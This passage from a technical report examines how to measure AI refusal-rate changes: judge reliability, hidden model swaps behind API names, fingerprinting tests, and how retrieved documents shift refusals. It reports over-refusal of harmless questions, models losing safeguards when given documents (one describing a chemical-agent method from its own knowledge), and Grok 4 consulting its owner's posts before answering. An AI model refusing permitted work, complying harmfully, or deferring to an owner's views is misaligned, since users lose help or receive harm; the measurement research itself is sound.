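A change in the judge's error rates can also hide a real effect. Suppose version 2 raises the true refusal rate from 20% to 26% but words refusals as friendly redirections, and the judge catches only 73% of them. If the false-positive rate stays at 3%, the measured refusal rate is 21.2%, almost the same as the 21.4% under version 1.

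Judges probably react to form. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that a change of tone alone shifts some judges' verdicts but barely affects others', and that telling the judge to grade only the content helps. Larsen's study of repeated runs provides further evidence. When its judge labelled identical texts twice, the labels differed in 0.44% of pairs for answers from one model and 3.61% for answers from another. The judge and its instructions were the same, so the judge's reliability depended on which model had written the answers.

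### How often judges are wrong

Labelling errors can outnumber real changes. A hand check of the 63 apparent flips in Kadadekar's batching study found that only 17 were real. The check covered only those flips, so it could not find real changes that the scoring had missed.

Larsen compared two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 35,005 answers, with three possible labels: refusal, partial help and compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers. But both called most answers refusals, so they would often have agreed by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

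$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two judges agreed mainly on the easy cases. They agreed on only 46% of the 7,072 answers that at least one of them labelled as something other than a refusal. One judge labelled 87.0% of all the answers as refusals, and the other labelled 80.4%. A tester who used the Llama judge for one policy version and Haiku for the other could therefore find a difference of more than 6 percentage points in the refusal rate even if the system's behaviour had not changed.

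In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, one person labelled 105 answers from the three commercial models without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 68.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.56. The judge matched 35 of the person's 38 compliance labels, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 clarifications, but only 5 of 27 safe-help labels. It labelled 15 of the other 22 safe-help answers as compliance.

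A policy that encourages safer alternatives would therefore change the category that this judge was worst at recognising. The figures for safe help, which rose from 2.77% to 6.75%, may greatly understate how common such answers were, although the person checked no answers from the ten open-weight models that made up most of the data.

Some of the human labels were also wrong. The person labelled four answers as treating outside text as data, but none met the written definition. The judge labelled 15 answers as compliance that the person labelled as safe help. Seven of those 15 contained no visible refusal or limit, so the judge may have been right about them.

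Gupta and Tanwisuth also labelled each answer with three versions of the judge's instructions, and the average kappa between the three sets of labels was 0.75. All three sets came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistakes.

### Differences between judges

Several studies from 2026 found that the choice of judge can affect a score more than the number of answers does. In Messing's analysis of 141 answers from a safety test, average differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the grading instructions. The judges rated 94% of answers safe, so the disagreement was concentrated in a few borderline answers.

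More answers would not have removed the average differences between judges. Messing showed this in a simulation using three model judges' scores for pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the panel's average only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals did reasonably well because they were wider.

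In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer two sets of test conversations and then judge one another's answers. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in scores on the general test. Three different models came first, depending on which model was the judge.

A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes judging harder, and used older models, so current judges labelling refusals may well be more consistent.

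Some of this variation cancels out in a comparison of policy versions. If a judge scores every answer half a point too high, the difference between two versions stays the same. The variation that remains comes from judges reacting differently to particular answers, which is the risk when a new policy changes how answers are written.

### Labels from people

The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample of answers from each version without seeing which version produced each answer or how the judge labelled it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, reports that its labelling form showed the judge's label, which could have biased the human labels towards the judge's.

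Hiding the version may not be enough if one policy produces bullet points and the other paragraphs, because the form reveals the version. People also make errors, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's check shows. At least two people should label each answer independently under the same written rules and then discuss their disagreements. If they can't agree whether the November answer is a refusal, the rules need a clearer definition of a refusal before anyone uses them to assess the judge.

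The tester should sample answers that appeared unchanged as well as those that appeared to change. Checking only the apparent changes can remove false ones, as Kadadekar's check did, but it can't reveal a refusal that the judge mislabelled as compliance under both versions.

### Several judges or a frozen judge

Using several judges from different companies reduces the influence of any one of them, and dividing the answers among them can save money. Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge method assigns judges to answers in rotation, so that each judge labels an equal share and their average differences cancel out. With five judgements per question on the general test, the wrong model came first in 20% of trials under this method, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen judge labelled every answer. In a policy test, the same judge should label both versions' answers to a given request, because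 differences between judges would otherwise add noise to the paired comparison.

Rotating judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. If every judge mistakes hedging for refusal, their average will contain the same false effect. Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't correct its bias either. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time, but a judge that consistently misreads an answer will be wrong in most of those verdicts.

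Another option is to keep only the answers on which the judges agree. When Larsen did this, the share of requests with more than one label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this may remove real variation along with errors, because borderline answers are the ones judges dispute. Those are also the answers a policy change is most likely to affect.

If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it between tests. The tester should therefore use one dated version of the judge, with one set of instructions, and label the answers from both policy versions in a single shuffled batch. Old answers should be relabelled too, since their saved labels may come from a different judge. Regularly running the judge on a fixed set of answers that people have labelled also helps, because a change in its labels on that set shows that the judge has drifted.

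A frozen judge can still become less accurate when the answers change. AI Watchman's phrase lists are an extreme case, because a list never changes unless someone edits it. Dai and colleagues had to replace almost the whole list when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which worded its refusals differently. The old list would have labelled some of GPT-5's refusals as compliance.

### Correcting the measured rates

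If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the earlier formula can be solved for the true refusal rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with the error rates estimated from a set of answers that people have labelled. In the worked example it gives the right result for both versions:

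$$\frac{0.214 - 0.03}{0.95 - 0.03} = 0.20, \qquad \frac{0.27 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

The correction requires separate error rates for each version. If the tester measures them only under version 1 and reuses them for version 2, the second calculation becomes (0.27 − 0.03)/0.92, or 26.1%. The false effect is then 6.1 points, larger than the 5.6 points without correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake in comparisons between models. The denominator $s - f$, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of answer. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference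 between them, before relying on a corrected comparison. The same advice applies when comparing two policy versions.

Dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies every error in the estimates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is more than twice as large at a $J$ of 0.44 as at 1. Having too few human labels in one category can make the result meaningless. The recommendation study's film data had only three examples of one category, and three of the four corrected rates for that data were negative.

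The correction still works when the human-labelled set has a different share of refusals from the main test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the mix of labels in this way and found almost no bias. The tester can therefore include extra refusals to measure the judge's sensitivity more precisely. But choosing answers because the judge labelled them refusals would leave out the refusals it missed and make its sensitivity look too high.

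Estimating the judge's error rates well takes many human labels. In the worked example, if people label 200 answers from each version, 40 of them refusals, uncertainty about those error rates alone leaves a margin of about ±5.4 points on the corrected difference. The correction removes the false effect on average, but the test can't rule out a real rise of 5 points. With 1,000 human labels per version, the margin falls to about ±2.4 points.

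Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, usually worked better when the judge was poor. PPI++ starts with the refusal rate people found in their sample. It then adjusts that rate by how far the judge's refusal rate on all the answers differs from the judge's rate on the sample, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is less informative. PPI++ does not divide by $J$, so a weak judge harms the estimate less, but people still have to label answers from both versions.

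## Whether both runs used the same model

When testers compare two policy versions, they assume that every run used the same model. They usually know only the model's name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to.

### What can change behind one name

Some model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect from one model to another. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Other names identify a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. Most snapshot names contain a date, but Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation, so the format of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that even with a snapshot, a provider may replace its software or hardware,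 or adjust the model in response to a new way around its safeguards.

If a model's weights are public, several companies may host it. A router such as OpenRouter chooses a host for each call unless the caller names one. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that most hosts of a model score about the same, but some match the others on one test and fall far below them on another, and the differences shift over time. Suppose host A refuses 20% of a set of requests and host B refuses 60%. If the router sends 80% of calls to A and the rest to B, the measured refusal rate is 28%. If it later splits the calls evenly, the rate rises to 40%, although neither host has changed.

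A caller can prevent this by naming the host and switching off fallbacks, but can't control routing inside a company. In 2025, routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks.

Hosts can also save memory by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantized copies of six small models with the originals. In nine cases, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved. With the mildest compression, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points. The largest of these models had about 7 billion weights, and quantization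 may affect bigger models less. Callers seldom know which copy they are using. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two. A caller who logs the whole response can detect some filtering by counting what *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) calls service-level refusals, which are replies that are empty or have a stop reason that mentions safety. Text that a host adds before the request, such as a system prompt, is harder to detect. In three incidents in 2025, altered system prompts changed the behaviour of xAI's assistant Grok on the social network X.

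### One Gemini name by two routes

In June 2026 a researcher working alone compared refusals from two routes to a model with the same name, gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The researcher sent each of 100 harmful requests through OpenRouter and Google's own API (the interface through which programs call a model) at the same time, with the same system prompt and temperature. Models from eleven companies graded the answers. By the median grade, the system reached through OpenRouter complied harmfully with 57% of the requests and the one reached through Google with 12%. All eleven graders found more harmful compliance through OpenRouter.

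The researcher also used a simpler measure that exaggerated the gap, a program (a parser) that looked for a tag marking the answer as compliance. Every answer through OpenRouter had some tag, but 84 of the 100 from Google had none, mostly because they were written in ordinary prose, so the parser didn't count them as compliance. It put the compliance rates at 57% for OpenRouter and 6% for Google, a ratio of nearly ten to one instead of nearly five to one.

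The researcher repeated the test three days later. By the parser's count, compliance was again 57% through OpenRouter and was 3% through Google. Between the two OpenRouter runs, 36 of the 100 labels flipped, 18 in each direction because the total stayed the same. When the two routes were compared, 51 requests in the first test and 54 in the second got compliance only through OpenRouter. No request in either test got compliance only through Google. A later null comparison sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter. Among the 83 requests with two usable answers, nine flipped in each direction.

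Pinning the version did not remove the difference. OpenRouter let the researcher choose between two services, labelled Vertex and AI Studio, and both reported the same dated version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. The parser classified 27% of Vertex's answers as compliant, compared with 2% of AI Studio's. AI Studio also tended to answer in prose without tags, but 94% of the untagged answers the researcher read in a later run were plain refusals, so most of the gap was real. When the researcher ran 20 of the requests five times on each service, compliance averaged 23% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio.

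Behaviour under the dated version also changed over time. Through OpenRouter, the parser's compliance rate was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% over twelve days. Each figure comes from one run per request, so the exact course is uncertain, but a fall of 38 points on 100 requests is about six standard errors. Routing could explain part of the fall. The rate was 27% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio, which would average 19% if OpenRouter had sent about two-thirds of the last day's requests to Vertex and the rest to AI Studio. But no mixture of those rates gives 57%, so something besides the split between the two probably changed too.

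None of this identifies the cause. The two services may have run different weights, or the same weights with different hidden prompts. OpenRouter may also have altered the requests before passing them on. Google's adjustable content filters are an unlikely cause, because compliance through Google's API was about the same with the filters off (3 of 100 requests) as with the default settings (4 of 80).

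In some refusals, the model's reasoning cited a numbered rule headed "STRICT REFUSAL", which appears nowhere in the logged system prompt. This happened in 73% of refusals through Google's own API, about 10% through AI Studio and none of the 227 through Vertex. The rule could have come from a hidden prompt, or the model could have picked it up in training or invented it. Its wording varied from answer to answer. When the researcher asked for the instructions, the system repeated a harmless test string planted in them but no such rule. The different rates are further evidence that the routes differed, but either a hidden prompt or different weights could explain them.

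The experiment shows that two systems with the same name and version string can refuse at very different rates, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It tested one model name through one router, and one person designed it, ran it and checked 32 of the answers by hand. The labels Vertex and AI Studio are OpenRouter's own, and outsiders can't confirm what they refer to.

### What providers disclose

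Abraham and Bucknall looked for public information that would settle such cases. They used documentation and ordinary API access to score nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other companies' models. They call a change silent if it affects users and the provider does not link it to a named version and date.

All nine companies offer versioned names, and five document a snapshot that developers can pin. Only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, but none discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using. The parent who asks about ibuprofen in an app therefore cannot find out whether the September and November answers came from the same model.

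Seven companies publish safety measurements, but none lets outsiders verify that the system now answering is the one it measured. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not match them to the snapshots developers call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. None of the nine companies ties its content policy to a model version, since these policies apply to the whole service. An outsider who has the dates of two policies therefore still cannot look up which weights were in use under each.

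Six of the nine also have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. These terms may discourage the tests that could fill this gap. One person did the scoring, and the co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure what companies publish, not how often they change their services, so a company with a low score may have a very stable service.

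### Tests for a changed model

If the provider doesn't disclose which model it ran, a caller can compare behaviour. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of outputs from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, counting each host's service for one model as an endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

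Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a cheaper kind of sample. Models asked to pick a number, letter or colour have favourites, and the favourites differ between models. The test puts five such questions to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times each and to the suspect endpoint 50 times each. For each question it computes

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

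where $O$ is how often an endpoint gave a particular answer and $E$ is how often it would be expected to if both endpoints had the same habits. Suppose the trusted endpoint picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 runs and the suspect endpoint in 20 of 50. Together they pick it 59% of the time, so the suspect should have picked it about 29.5 times. The statistic is 7.9, a value that chance would reach only about 0.5% of the time.

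The test then combines the five probabilities $p_j$:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right]$$

A probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while 0.005 adds 64. If one question gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined probability is 2.5%, so a single question can be enough to flag a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Miao and colleagues tried the test on 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models they studied most closely, it was right more than 99% of the time, and each check cost under five cents.

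Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies which model is answering rather than testing whether two endpoints differ. Parikh collected one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" from 94 models and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The method attributes new answers to the model most likely to have produced them, and with forty answers it picks the right model 92.5% of the time.

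Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the number of input tokens billed was exactly the same as for Gemma 4. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick with no host specified had the same token counts as this endpoint. A policy test that let OpenRouter choose the host could therefore have mixed two companies' models.

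To monitor models over time, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At a temperature of 0, an unchanged model keeps producing both tokens, but even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The endpoints were among the cheapest on offer, so the result is weak evidence about the leading assistants.

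### A changed wrapper around unchanged weights

These tests compare behaviour, so many changes besides new weights can trigger them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes its test as sensitive to any observable deviation, including one caused by added prompt text. Parikh reports in *AgentProv* that two such tests wrongly rejected the genuine model 67% and 53% of the time when a host added a system prompt.

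Miao and colleagues tried up to 26 changes of settings on each of four models without changing the weights. Neutral system prompts and other minor changes raised the alarm in at most 31% of checks on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but often raised it on the other three models. Moderate changes, such as asking for answers in a structured data format, raised it in at least 99% of checks on DeepSeek Flash. Yet some of the changes they classed as large never raised it on Claude or DeepSeek. The alarm can therefore go off when the model hasn't changed, and it can miss a change to the wrapper. For example, a new rule about children's medicines might not affect which colour a model picks.

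Tests that identify the nearest model tolerate changes in the prompt better than equality tests do. In Parikh's experiments, a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, but with enough answers the method still named the right model about nine times in ten. Using both kinds of test narrows the possible explanations. Parikh's equality test flagged 22 endpoints as different from other hosts of the same model, but 18 of them still matched the advertised model. A difference in settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering, could plausibly explain such cases.

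Bills are a more direct sign of added text, because hosts charge for input tokens. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens a host reports with the number the model's official format would produce for the same messages. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 tokens with xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. Differences in how models divide text into tokens are too small to explain a hundredfold gap. Of 95 endpoints that could be compared with other hosts of the same model, 19 charged for extra tokens, and 15 of those still matched the advertised model.

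However, a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text. Five models gave the correct current date even though the bills covered only the question. The token count would also stay the same if a host replaced one hidden rule with another of equal length.

Tests can also miss partial swaps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a substitute model supplied a fifth of the answers, an equality test flagged the service about as rarely as it would one that made no substitutions. Such a test could miss a new model that a provider is trying out on a small share of its traffic.

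### Old policy in May, new policy in June

Suppose a tester measures a refusal rate of 20% under the old policy in May and 50% under the new one in June. If the service also changed between the two months, the true rates might be these:

| | Service in May | Service in June |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20% (measured) | 40% |
| New policy | 30% | 50% (measured) |

Suppose the policy raised refusals by 10 points and a change in the service raised them by 20. The tester sees only the total rise of 30. The same rise could also come from a policy effect of 30 points with no change in the service, or from a policy that lowered refusals while the service raised them by more than 30. Ten thousand more runs in each month would make both measured refusal rates more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of the rise came from the policy and how much from the service.

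Gemini's fall from 57% to 19% through OpenRouter would have looked like a 38-point policy effect if a policy had been introduced during those twelve days.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran a small set of programming tasks by hand on several Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database task passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but with three to five runs per task, ordinary randomness is just as likely. They acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell these causes apart.

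### What an outsider can do

The best remedy is to run the old policy again in June, interleaved with the new one. This fills in the missing 40% in the table and gives the correct effect for June's service, 10 points. The tester should name the host, turn off fallbacks, and log the version string, stop reason and billed tokens of every run. If any of these changes partway through, that is a reason to analyse the runs before and after the change separately.

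Interleaving the runs doesn't prevent a change of model caused by the new policy itself. For instance, a stricter filter may send more requests to a substitute model. Requests under the two policies then reach different models however well the tester shuffles the runs. The measured effect is still an effect of the update, but it doesn't show how the original model responds to the new rules.

An outsider often can't rerun the old policy, because it was part of the provider's own app. An unchanged control arm can help here. The tester sends the same requests to something the policy shouldn't affect, such as the same model through the API with a fixed system prompt, and keeps doing so before, during and after the change. If $O$ and $N$ are the refusal rates in the app under the old and new policies, and $C$ is the rate in the control arm, the estimated effect is

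$$\hat{\tau} = (N_{\text{June}} - O_{\text{May}}) - (C_{\text{June}} - C_{\text{May}})$$

If refusals in the control arm rise from 15% to 35%, the estimate is 30 − 20, or 10 points. This estimate is valid only if the change in the service would have changed refusals equally in both arms. That is a strong assumption, because the app and the API may use different snapshots, and in the Gemini experiment two routes that reported the same snapshot behaved very differently.

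As a further check, the tester sends probe requests, such as the one-word questions or the prompts with tied tokens, throughout the test without the policy text. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents a year for an average endpoint in their sample. If the answers to the probes shift during the test, the model or its wrapper has probably changed. If they stay the same, a complete swap of the model is unlikely, but a new filter that acts only on medical questions would not affect them.

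Open weights allow a stronger control because outsiders can run the published model themselves, with their own prompt and no hidden filter. Comparing two hosts is a weaker control. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) collected answers from DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's website and Amazon's cloud service. If only the website's version avoids a topic, the cause is more likely to be something DeepSeek added there than the published weights.

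### What only a provider can do

A provider can record exactly what produced each answer, for example by attaching a hash, a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes too. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who notes the hash can request the same deployment months later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the version identified by that hash.

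For policy tests, separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software would be more useful than a single hash of the whole configuration. A single hash would change with every edit to the policy, so a tester couldn't use it to check that everything else had stayed the same. With separate hashes, the tester could confirm that two runs differed only in the system prompt.

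A provider that has kept May's weights, filters and software can also replay requests on them. The 30% in the table comes from running the new policy on May's system, which outsiders cannot do once that system is no longer available. This test also shows whether the policy would have had the same effect on the earlier model.

Hashes and replays depend on the provider's honesty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way to reduce that dependence. The provider commits in advance to a set of weights and then supplies proofs that its answers came from them. These proofs would very probably reveal a switch to another model. Committing to the weights alone would not reveal a new hidden prompt or filter, so the provider would have to commit to those as well.

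## Retrieved documents as a rival cause and as a channel for the policy

If a system searches before it answers, its answer may change because it retrieved different documents. Sometimes the policy didn't cause that difference. For example, the manufacturer may have moved the ibuprofen label to another web address, or the search engine may have started to rank other pages above it. Retrieval is then a rival cause, and the tester needs to keep it from affecting the comparison.

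But a policy can determine whether the system searches, where it looks and what it looks for. If version 2 requires the model to look for the product's label before it discusses a child's dose, any new documents are part of the policy's effect. Retrieval is then a channel through which the policy acts, and a tester who blocks retrieval will fail to measure part of that effect.

### Total and direct effects

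The total effect of a new policy is the difference it makes when each version searches freely. The direct effect is the difference it makes when both versions read the same documents. Let $p(v, d)$ be the probability that the assistant refuses under version $v$ after reading documents $d$, and let $D_v$ be the documents it finds when it searches under version $v$. Then

$$\text{total} = E[p(2, D_2)] - E[p(1, D_1)], \qquad \text{direct}(d) = p(2, d) - p(1, d)$$

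where $E$ is the average over many searches. Suppose the assistant refuses the parent's question at these rates:

| | Label among the documents | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Version 2 | 10% | 90% |

Version 1 has no rule about labels, and the model's searches find a label in 20% of runs. Version 2 requires the model to look for the label, and it finds one in 70% of runs. Under version 1, the model refuses 10% of the time when it finds a label and 40% when it doesn't, so it refuses in 34% of all runs (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%). Under version 2, those rates are 10% and 90%, which also gives 34% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%). The total effect of the policy change on the refusal rate is therefore zero.

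Now the tester freezes the documents by giving both versions the ones that version 1 found. Version 2 refuses 74% of the time, so the direct effect is 40 points. Freezing has removed the benefit of the better search, which is itself an effect of the policy, so the test shows a rise in refusals that no user would experience. If both versions get version 2's documents instead, the direct effect is only 15 points, because most runs then include the label. A direct effect therefore means little unless the tester says which documents both versions read.

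An operator who wants to know what users will notice after an update needs the total effect. The direct effect is more useful for checking a rule's wording, because it shows whether the rule changes how the model treats the same material. If the policy doesn't influence the search and the frozen documents are typical of what the system finds, the two effects are the same, and freezing the documents only removes noise.

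The total effect also depends on what is on the web. If the manufacturer takes the label offline, neither version can find it, and the total effect rises from zero to 50 points. A tester who ran version 1 before the page disappeared and version 2 afterwards would measure 56 points. Interleaving the runs avoids this error.

Freezing the documents by switching search off and pasting them in could itself change the refusal rate. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in ordinary conversation with refusals when a model uses tools, and reports that much of the difference appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. It is safer to leave the search tool in place under both versions and have it return the saved documents, whatever query the model sends.

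### How much the documents can change

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) provided some of the first evidence that harmless documents can weaken refusals. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from a Wikipedia search. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained harmful answers, and the model still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when given the other sets.

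An and colleagues let the search engine choose the documents, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled what each model read. They asked five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 346 harmful questions that have answers in Wikipedia articles. They asked each model every question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles on subjects such as gardening. The table gives the share of questions that two of the models answered correctly.

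| | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An operator whose index gained or lost one article could therefore see a large change in behaviour with no change in policy.

These figures measure accuracy, not harm. Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether each response conveyed the information in a reference answer. Three safety classifiers judged harm separately, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Responses were judged unsafe less often than they were judged accurate. The classifiers passed some accurate answers about historical events and non-violent crimes, and others that the model had labelled as educational.

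A response can also be harmful without matching the reference answer. Qwen was about as accurate with same-topic articles as with no documents, but the classifiers judged more of its responses unsafe when it had the articles. For example, it refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With same-topic articles, it responded that they didn't contain the answer, then described a method from its own knowledge.

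Retrieved text can also increase refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful documents. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful documents. Qwen 1.5 7B refused only 4.7%. If the parent's search began to return pages about deliberate overdoses, some models might refuse more often under the same rules.

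### Whether any added text weakens refusals

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, argue that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. They let several models search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 68% when it could search Wikipedia. When they studied Llama 3.2 3B more closely, most of the fall in refusals came with a single retrieved document. More documents and more rounds of searching lowered refusals only slightly, and a more accurate search did not make the model less safe.

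Indira Saravanan and Fraser found, by contrast, that unrelated articles produced the safest behaviour in all five of their models. With same-topic articles, judged harm in three models was about the same as without documents, or lower. It rose slightly in Phi-4 and more clearly in Qwen. They conclude that long context alone doesn't explain the loss of safety.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of added text. When Yu and colleagues gave a model access to search, they also gave it tools and instructions to find and summarise information. They suggest that the instructions may steer a model towards completing the task instead of judging whether it should. They also did not test the model with irrelevant documents.

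In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the instructions changed along with the documents. The model was told to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents, and only the documents when it had them. A model that follows the second instruction can't answer a question about explosives from an article on gardening, even if it would otherwise answer. The number of documents also differed, with one in the answer-bearing condition and usually three in the other two. Each model answered each question once per condition, at a temperature of 0.

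The results are good evidence that relevance matters, and they count against the claim that any added text will produce more harmful answers. They don't show that unrelated text has no effect on how readily a model refuses. A better test would supply unrelated articles, let the model use its own knowledge, and keep the same instructions and tools in the runs without documents.

### "I can't find it" and "I won't say"

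A model given unhelpful documents often declines because it lacks the information. For example, Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4 about a book's method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 refused because the request was harmful. With unrelated articles, it replied that the documents were about gardening and didn't mention the book. A judge that recorded only whether the model refused would give both replies the same label.

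The two replies should lead to different behaviour once the system retrieves the missing document. Ministral 3 8B correctly answered 0.9% of the harmful questions when given unrelated articles and 90.7% when given the article containing the answer. Its apparent caution depended almost entirely on the articles it was given. If a tester counts "I can't find it" as a policy refusal, worse retrieval will look like a stricter policy.

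A model's poor reading of documents can have the same effect. Gemma 7B was among the safest models in An and colleagues' test with documents. But in a test of extracting answers from documents, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions, while none of the other ten models refused more than 4.7%.

The reasons for refusals are hard to tell apart by their wording. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a model sorted refusals into safety, lack of information and other reasons, and two people who checked 100 of its labels agreed with about 85% of them. Most of their disagreements concerned responses that began by saying the documents were missing and then answered anyway. Some replies gave both safety and lack of information as reasons, so they need both labels.

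A reply that gives one reason can have two causes. "I can't give an amount because I couldn't find the label" sounds like the result of a failed search, but the refusal may also depend on the new rule. Comparing the versions with and without the label would show whether it does.

### Grok 4's searches for its owner's views

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. According to Gizmodo, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and required a one-word answer. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts on X and 35 web pages, then replied "Israel".

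Willison (2025) got the same result on the first attempt and published the log in *Grok*, showing the steps from instruction to answer. The system prompt required Grok to look for sources representing all sides when a controversial question needed a search, and did not mention Musk. In its reasoning, Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, described the topic as controversial and suggested a search. It then searched X for posts from Musk's account about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its searches returned 19 posts and ten web pages, and it answered "Israel".

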